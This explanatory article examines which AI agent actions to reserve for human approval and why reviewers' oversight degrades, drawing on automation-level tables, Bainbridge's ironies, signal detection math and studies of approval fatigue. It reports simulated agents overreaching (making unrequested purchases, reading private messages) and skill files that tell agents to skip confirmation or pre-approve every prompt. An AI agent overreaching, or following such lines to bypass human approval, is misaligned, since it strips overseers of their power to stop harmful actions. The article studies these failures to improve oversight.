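# Which decisions to reserve for humans, and whether reserving them erodes human skill

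## What it means to reserve a decision for a human

A reserved action is one that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not complete without a human decision, or may not take at all. A company that lets an AI system run its servers or pay its bills will usually hand over the routine work and reserve a short list of actions, such as deleting customer data or moving more than a certain sum. This list is called the reserved set. Reserving actions for human decision assumes that people can still judge them well when the AI system does nearly all of the surrounding work. By the early 1980s, psychologists who studied automated plants and cockpits had begun to doubt this. Their doubts bear on which actions to reserve, because human review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer can judge the action well.

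### Agents and the forms of reservation

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments. It works towards a goal through many steps, most of which take effect without anyone reading them first, whereas a chatbot's answer can be read and ignored. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, describe agents that edit files and publish changes to shared software, operate phones and browsers, send messages and buy things. Because agents work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list in advance everything they might do wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that somebody has to assess an agent's actions while it runs, and that testing beforehand cannot replace this.

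The simplest way to reserve a decision for a human is to require approval before an action. When an agent is about to run a command that would, for example, erase a folder, its software shows a person an approval request, which is a message seeking permission for that one action. The command doesn't run until that person, called the reviewer, answers. The reviewer's power to stop the action is called a veto.

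Approval can also cover a whole plan. The agent writes out what it intends to do, the reviewer accepts or rejects the plan, and the agent carries out the steps without asking again. This reduces interruptions and shows the reviewer how the steps relate to each other, which is seldom clear from a single command. But the reviewer has approved only a description, which the agent may not follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

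With a time window, the agent announces an action and carries it out when the window closes, unless someone objects. The reviewer has the same power as when approval is required, but silence now allows the action instead of blocking it, so the action goes ahead even if the reviewer is asleep or in a meeting.

Finally, an operator may reserve some actions for people. For example, an agent might be able to draft a bank transfer but not have the password needed to send it.

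Reservations also differ in how they are enforced. Some are enforced by the software around the AI model, which will not run the command until somebody presses a key. Others exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, which another sentence can cancel. Sanko and Tian examined 1.53 million "skills", reusable files of instructions that agents load for particular kinds of task. They estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human control, for instance by telling the agent to proceed without approval, and that most such lines apply unconditionally. An operator who copies one of these files may unknowingly let the agent make decisions that were reserved for a human.

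Human involvement of some kind is common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents built on that company's models. According to a summary by the software firm Cosmic, 73% of tool calls (single uses of a program or command) appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But requests to approve individual actions can be rare. In one mode of the coding tool Cursor, a second AI model screens the doubtful actions, and Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations.

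### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had terms for these arrangements long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines could not yet do this work, so Sheridan and Verplank laid out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Most later writers use a condensed version, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. The right-hand column below adds the form of reservation corresponding to each level.

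| Level | Division of the decision | Form of reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | Only a person may act |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | Only a person may act |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | Only a person may act |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | Only a person may act |
| 5 | The computer acts on its suggestion if the human approves | Approval before the action |
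| 6 | The computer acts after a limited time unless the human vetoes | Time window for a veto |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human | None |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human if asked | None |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human if it so decides | None |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the human | None |

Condensing the list changed level 6. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original table, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list gives the human only "a restricted time to veto", which a designer could satisfy with a ten-second window. They also noticed that the original table includes functions for approving and starting an action but none for stopping one.

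Sheridan and Verplank's table has no row for approving a plan, because they meant it for "a single elemental decisive step". If a reviewer approves a plan of forty steps, the plan as a whole is at level 5 and each step inside it is at level 7 or above. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. So knowing that a human approves a machine's decisions is of little use without knowing how much the human approves at a time. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

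Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own degree of automation. Suppose a fraud-detection agent collects a customer's transactions, scores them for suspicious patterns, proposes to freeze the account, and freezes it. An operator who reserves the freeze for a person has put that person at the deciding stage only. The agent still chose which transactions to show and how to read them. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. A reviewer in that position can refuse the freeze, but has little to base a refusal on except the agent's account.

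### Bainbridge's argument

The levels and stages describe who does what. They don't describe how that division affects the person over the years, which is the subject of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch recalls, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that many people at that time wanted to remove human error by removing the operators.

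Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. The designer automates every task they can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and to take over, or call somebody, when it goes wrong.

Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves it to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has only watched for years can become a beginner again. By the time the operator has to take over, something has already gone wrong, and the situation requires more than ordinary skill.

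A person also needs knowledge to make a reserved decision. People retrieve what they know more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that they develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

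A working operator also keeps track of what the process is doing and what it will probably do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn this. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information until there has been time to check and think.

Bainbridge thought watching was in some ways the worse duty, even though it looks easier. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because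 the computer has the job precisely for deciding faster than a person and weighing more factors. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should win when the two differ.

Together, these steps imply that automation paradoxically leaves the operator with a job that only someone already running the process could do. Frequent failures would give operators practice, but the most reliable systems give them hardly any and may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also noted that the job hurt morale. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

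Strauch found that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016. The paper reports no experiment, however, and some of its points apply to AI agents better than others. Refusing a command takes no manual skill, and there is often less time pressure. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, and an approval request, unlike a plant drifting out of control, can usually wait, though a short veto window restores the time pressure. Her points about knowledge apply better. She argued that use and feedback maintain knowledge, and an engineer who no longer writes the code gets less of both. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same concern, asking when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to sense a missing clause.

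Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight is harder with agents than it was in the control room. An agent's user is expected to check that it is acting safely while also trying to get something done, and the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search result does nothing until someone evaluates it, while an agent's user has to follow a plan already under way and authorise parts of it. This is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but experiments are needed to show whether they will fail to adapt.

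### Measuring a veto

Those experiments need to score reviewers on two measures. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones stopped. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who stops every action has a perfect hit rate but also prevents any work from getting done.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The theory supposes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, stronger or weaker, and that the reviewer refuses when the impression passes some threshold. Impressions of harmless requests scatter around one average in a bell curve. Impressions of harmful requests scatter around a higher average, in a curve of the same width. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages,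 in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. Suppose a reviewer stops 50% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. Five per cent lies below a point about 1.64 standard deviations under the centre, so z(0.05) is about −1.64. The reviewer's d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

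A reviewer's hit rate can change greatly with no change in sensitivity. If suspicion lowers the threshold for refusal until the reviewer refuses 20% of harmless actions, the hit rate rises to about 79%. If trust raises the threshold until the reviewer refuses only 1% of them, the hit rate falls to about 25%. A low hit rate alone therefore does not show whether a reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones or has become reluctant to refuse.

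Prevalence, the share of approval requests that are harmful, matters even though it does not appear in the formula, because it determines how many harmless requests a reviewer must check for each harmful one.

Suppose an agent maintains a payment service by restarting servers, installing updates, changing settings and retrying failed transfers. It takes 1,000 actions a day, and on average one is harmful, such as a settings change that pays some merchants twice. If a human reviewed every action, the prevalence of harmful actions among those reviewed would be one in a thousand. The operator can raise that prevalence by reserving a well-chosen subset of actions for review, which leaves out mostly harmless ones. But if the subset is badly chosen, it may also leave out the harmful action, and then even a good reviewer won't see it.

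### Five ways a veto can fail

Even when the harmful change reaches the payment service's reviewer, it can get through for five reasons, which differ in how quickly they develop and how they can be fixed. First, the reviewer's attention may have worn out after a long run of requests. This can happen within a single session, and rest or fewer requests should help. (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which only 143 of 1,053 testers stopped a planted dangerous command.) Second, a well-rested reviewer may still approve the change because errors are rare and the agent has nearly always been right. This trust grows with the agent's record, and rest doesn't reduce it, but planting known errors among the real requests might. Third, the reviewer may lack context, even on the very first request. An alert and expert engineer may not know that another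 team is moving the payment records that afternoon, and needs a briefing and time to take it in. Fourth, an engineer who used to make such changes by hand may have gradually lost the skill after stopping, and needs to practise the work itself to regain it. Fifth, an engineer hired after the agent took over may never have acquired the skill. A refresher course wouldn't help that engineer, who has to learn the work from the beginning in a workplace where the agent already does it.

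## How repeated approval requests lose the reviewer's attention

Reviewers lose attention through habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A developer who sees an approval request for the first time reads the command, works out what it would do and approves it. After fifty harmless commands, the developer expects the next one to be harmless too and approves it as soon as the request appears. Each quick approval is reasonable individually, since reading takes time and almost never changes the answer, but a developer who has stopped reading will also approve a harmful command.

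Engineers call this decline in scrutiny approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the term to users of Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the share at 97%.

However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in the payment service described earlier, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. To find out whether reviewers read the requests, somebody has to insert a harmful one and see whether they reject it.

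### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned such a test before it changed Claude Code's default setting in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

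Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers added very little, refusing only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Another 110 commands got past both.

Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but a long run of prompts can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some may have brought the habit of clicking yes from other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

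It is also unclear whether the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe ones. Suppose that early in a session they refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in ordinary work. A fall from 17% to 5% in refusals of dangerous commands corresponds to raising the threshold for refusal by about 0.69 standard deviations. The same shift would cut refusals of harmless prompts from 3% to about 0.5%. So the testers could have become more reluctant to refuse anything while judging commands as well as before. Reading times would help to distinguish this from a decline in judgment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated.

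The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, though one with a deadline may read less carefully. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who had answered more than 50 prompts by then may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used the result to justify the new default. The programmer Willison (2026) nonetheless accepted that constant requests lead to unsafe clicking, but doubted Anthropic's separate claims about how well the classifier resists attackers.

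Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do different work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, which are far more numerous.

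In two experiments by researchers outside the company, reviewers did better, but under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. If refusals of required actions count as false alarms, that is a d′ of about 1.8. Some of the overreach was mild. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call.

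Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones (d′ of about 1.3). Participants in both experiments were fairly fresh, since they answered fewer than twenty prompts and had no other work to do. Harmful requests were also common, which by itself makes them easier to catch. Even so, participants approved 40% of the overreach in one experiment and more than half of the unsafe requests in the other.

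### What people do with prompts in daily work

Many users switch approval prompts off. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets a class of commands run without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Some allow every shell command, and far more allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

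An allow-rule also lasts longer than the annoyance that led to it. A user who writes one to stop prompts about a harmless script has approved, without seeing it, whatever the agent runs through the same interpreter a month later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts that gave the user too little information played a part in 31. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

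Many users who keep the prompts don't read them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

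Practitioners also check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. This is sensible, but it works only if harmful requests look unusual, and a settings change that causes some merchants to be paid twice may look like any other settings change.

A similar drift appears in code review, where a person reads finished code before it is added to a shared project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that the approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from the agent Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose rate moved by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. Some increase would be reasonable if reviewers were learning that the agents write good code, but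 the effort they put into their comments fit habituation better than a change in trust alone.

### Whether experienced users have stopped overseeing

In Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

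The rise in automatic approval could mean that oversight lapses as people grow comfortable. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, so if Anthropic is right, automatic approval and interruptions should rise together, as they did. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

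The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Most of these users were steering the agent towards a better result, so they were paying attention, but this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

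The change is also modest. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic offers other explanations for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier.

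These data don't show whether users' oversight lapsed or they only changed their method. Finding out would take a trial like the one with the testers, but with the dangerous command placed in a session that the user is only monitoring. Monitoring suits ordinary programming, where people can test the code and restore an earlier version. It suits reserved actions less well, because an interruption prevents harm only if it comes before the action finishes. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so it could delete a database while the user looks away for a minute.

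### Earlier evidence from hospitals and security warnings

Hospitals had this trouble with much simpler systems. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with drug-safety alerts, for instance when a new drug might react badly with one the patient already takes, and doctors dismiss a large share of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used electronic health records to test two possible causes. One was cognitive overload, where clinicians have too much work, or work that is too complex, and must spend effort separating informative alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly.

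The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overloaded reviewer needs less work and requests that are easier to tell apart, while a desensitised reviewer needs fewer repetitions of the same request, even on a quiet day. Either problem could have caused the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues described both. One said there were too many requests to go through, and another clicked through the repeated ones without looking closely.

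Clinical evidence on the number of alerts points the same way but is not strong. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on self-reports, and it compared different nurses at one point in time, so busy wards could have produced both more alerts and more overrides.

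The timing of requests matters as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. A developer who gets an agent's permission request while working on something else is in much the same position. One participant reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. So if reviewers don't complain about approval requests, it may only be because they have stopped reading them.

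Research on computer security warnings, which also predates AI agents, found similar habits. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and people accept consent boxes that resemble familiar boilerplate. Repeated exposure to warnings reduces attention further. But the same research found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so people don't become equally habituated to every prompt.

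A drug alert or browser warning appears because software has matched the case to a known danger. An agent's approval request often appears only because the action is of a certain type, such as running a command, with no sign that this particular command is suspect. The reviewer therefore has even less reason to expect the request to be worth reading.

### Instruction files that tell agents not to ask

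An allow-rule stops the prompts for the user who wrote it. Some of the skills that Sanko and Tian studied contain lines that loosen human control, which can stop the prompts for everyone who copies those skills. In a sample they labelled by hand, 33.9% of such lines used permission flags, which are command options that can, for example, answer yes to every prompt in advance. Another 27.4% were instructions to skip confirmation, and 16.0% were instructions to keep going where the agent would otherwise stop.

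Most of these lines appear to exist for convenience. The odds of containing one were 1.7 to 1.8 times as high for skills that run shell commands, install software packages or use administrator rights as for other skills with the same amount of text about oversight. Sanko and Tian presume that waiting for a human is most tedious in this kind of work. Mistakes in this work can also do a lot of damage.

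The lines that loosen oversight reach many agents through a few popular files. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with such lines accounted for half of all copies of these skills. When people edited a skill, 93.4% of the edited versions left the oversight instructions unchanged.

However, lines that tighten human control were 2.7 times as common as lines that loosen it, and skills that change a project's shared code history had twice the odds of containing a tightening line. The study measured what the files contain, not what agents do. An agent may disregard a line, and an approval request enforced by the surrounding software will still appear unless the agent finds a way around it.

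### How many requests to make, and about what

The fall in refusals within a session and the time it takes to read each request properly are both reasons to make fewer requests. Hossain and colleagues compared their conventional prompt with a fuller one that showed the user's original restriction, the exact action, the relevant history and the combined effect. With the fuller prompt, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55% to 24.2%, and the median decision time doubled from about 16 to 33 seconds. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 1,000 of the payment service's daily actions would take more than nine hours, and reviewing twenty would take eleven minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource, though the best number of requests depends on which actions they cover.

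Fewer requests do not guarantee that people read them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, one group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing whether the assistant should always act, never act, or ask first. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Yet the share of overreaching actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the other group.

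Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already protected themselves. The approval rates are not strictly comparable, because members of the rule-writing group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of these members later, without random assignment. Eighteen prompts are also too few to support much of a conclusion about a working day with hundreds. Still, the result shows that an operator cannot assume reviewers will examine requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

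Asking users to approve plans looks more promising. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually arrives when the user has just described the task and still has it in mind, and each plan is different, so users are less likely to approve it out of habit. But a user may reject a plan only because another approach seems better, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions. Anthropic did not plant a dangerous step in a plan to see how many users would catch it.

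A single approval at the start or end of the work is probably not enough. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that reviewers judge more accurately that way, but a checkpoint partway through also lets them catch an agent that has departed from its plan. For the payment service, this suggests one approval for the day's maintenance plan and a separate request before any change to how merchants get paid. The second request should state how the change would affect payments and look different from the prompts that engineers approve all day.

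## How rare errors and trusted advice lower detection

A rested, skilled engineer who gets only a handful of approval requests a day from the payment service may still approve the change that pays merchants twice, because almost every earlier request was harmless. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. People also come to trust an automated system that has usually been right, so they check it less and may accept its advice when it is wrong.

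### Rare targets in laboratories, airports and clinics

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered displays that somewhat resembled X-ray images of luggage. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found a similar effect when they asked people to look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Under ordinary conditions, misses rose from 10% when half the displays held a tool to 31% when 2% did. Participants had unlimited time, and Fleck and Mitroff had warned them not to start answering "no" automatically.

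The effect extends beyond students in laboratories. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found it with road hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth, where they were plentiful and the screeners detected them better. The improvement persisted when the objects became scarce again.

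The most realistic test was in a hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added so few cases that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

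The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because nobody's treatment depended on the answers given in the laboratory. That difference probably doesn't explain the better laboratory results, since it should have made the readers less careful. Evans and colleagues could not have raised prevalence to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would have taken far too long.

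People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a smartphone game that simulates airport screening, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who regularly catches accidental deletions may miss a rarer error, such as a duplicated payment, even if harmful requests are fairly common overall.

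### Why refusing less often can be the right response

In the signal detection model described earlier, a reviewer's hit rate can fall without any loss of sensitivity. The same model gives the best threshold for refusing at any prevalence. Put the average impression from a harmless request at 0 and the average from a harmful one at d′, and let p be the prevalence. An impression of strength x is more likely to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one by a factor of

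e^(d′x − d′²/2)

This factor considers only the impression. To get the odds that the request is harmful, the reviewer must multiply it by p/(1−p), the odds before looking. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the reviewer should refuse when the resulting odds are above 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the best threshold:

x = d′/2 + ln((1−p)/p)/d′

When half of all requests are harmful, the second term is zero and the threshold lies midway between the two averages. As harmful requests become rarer, the second term grows and the reviewer needs a stronger impression of danger before refusing. The hit rate is the share of the harmful curve that lies above the threshold. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should subtract ln(k)/d′ from the threshold.

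For a fairly good reviewer, with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 8% | Equal | 2.22 | 41% | 1.3% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 times | 1.34 | 75% | 9% |

A 10% hit rate minimises the total number of errors when only 1% of requests are harmful. Of 1,000 requests, 10 are then harmful. With the threshold at 1.00, the reviewer would miss one or two of these and wrongly refuse about 157 harmless requests. With the threshold at 3.30, the reviewer would miss nine but wrongly refuse perhaps one harmless request in every 2,000 requests. This calculation gives a missed duplicate payment the same weight as a needlessly delayed restart. If a miss counts for 50 times as much as a wrong refusal, the best hit rate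 returns to about 75%, and the reviewer wrongly refuses about 90 of every 1,000 requests.

An operator can therefore raise reviewers' hit rate without improving their skill, by persuading them to refuse more readily. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose automated checker has just failed. In the model, its staff detect 21.5% of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if they accept 20%. But somebody has to deal with the extra refusals, and a manager who complains about delays is in effect asking reviewers to go back to refusing less readily.

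### How closely people follow the rule

People in these experiments moved their thresholds in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the average error rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.7 both when half the displays held a tool and when 2% did, so participants were equally able to tell displays with a tool from those without one. Their threshold rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, while the formula gives a rise of about 1.0 if the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same. These figures are rough because false alarms were very rare.

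The radiologists raised their threshold much less than the formula predicts. Their false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance and corresponds to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations. If a miss is equally bad in both settings, relative to a false alarm, the formula gives a rise of about 2.6 standard deviations. With that rise, the radiologists would have found only about 8% of the cancers in the clinic, but they found 70%. They may adjust too little to rarity, or they may consider a missed cancer far worse when the patient is real. To explain the whole difference, a miss would have to count for roughly fifty times as much in the clinic as in the laboratory, relative to a false alarm.

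Their sensitivity also seems to have been lower in the clinic, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 1.8. A grant summary on Grantome likewise notes that several studies found the shift in threshold too small to explain the whole prevalence effect. Another cause is that people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The equivalent for an approval request would be reading only the first line of a command.

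People also answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays held a tool, these participants missed 27% of the tools at first and 10% after corrections. They had often seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would happen in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues later pointed out that the measure used in that study ignores where readers set their threshold for calling something a cancer. It would not reveal a reader who had become reluctant to call anything a cancer.

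Haste can't be the full explanation either. In a simulated baggage search that Schneier (2010) describes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 98% of bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as the formula predicts, but people did not answer "yes" any faster. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only attempt that helped was giving people bursts of searches with feedback in which targets were common, and this also increased false alarms.

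A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to this drift. If they are right, much of the prevalence effect is a failure of attention, so the effect is harder to distinguish from approval fatigue.

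Approving a command differs from finding a tool in a picture because the reviewer has to work out what the command would do, often from text with no visible sign of danger. The argument about thresholds should still apply, because it requires only that the reviewer be uncertain and decide how much suspicion justifies refusal. The evidence on eye movements and hasty key presses is less certain to apply. Reviewers may still be able to take back some hasty approvals if the software waits a few seconds before running the command.

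### Complacency about reliable automation

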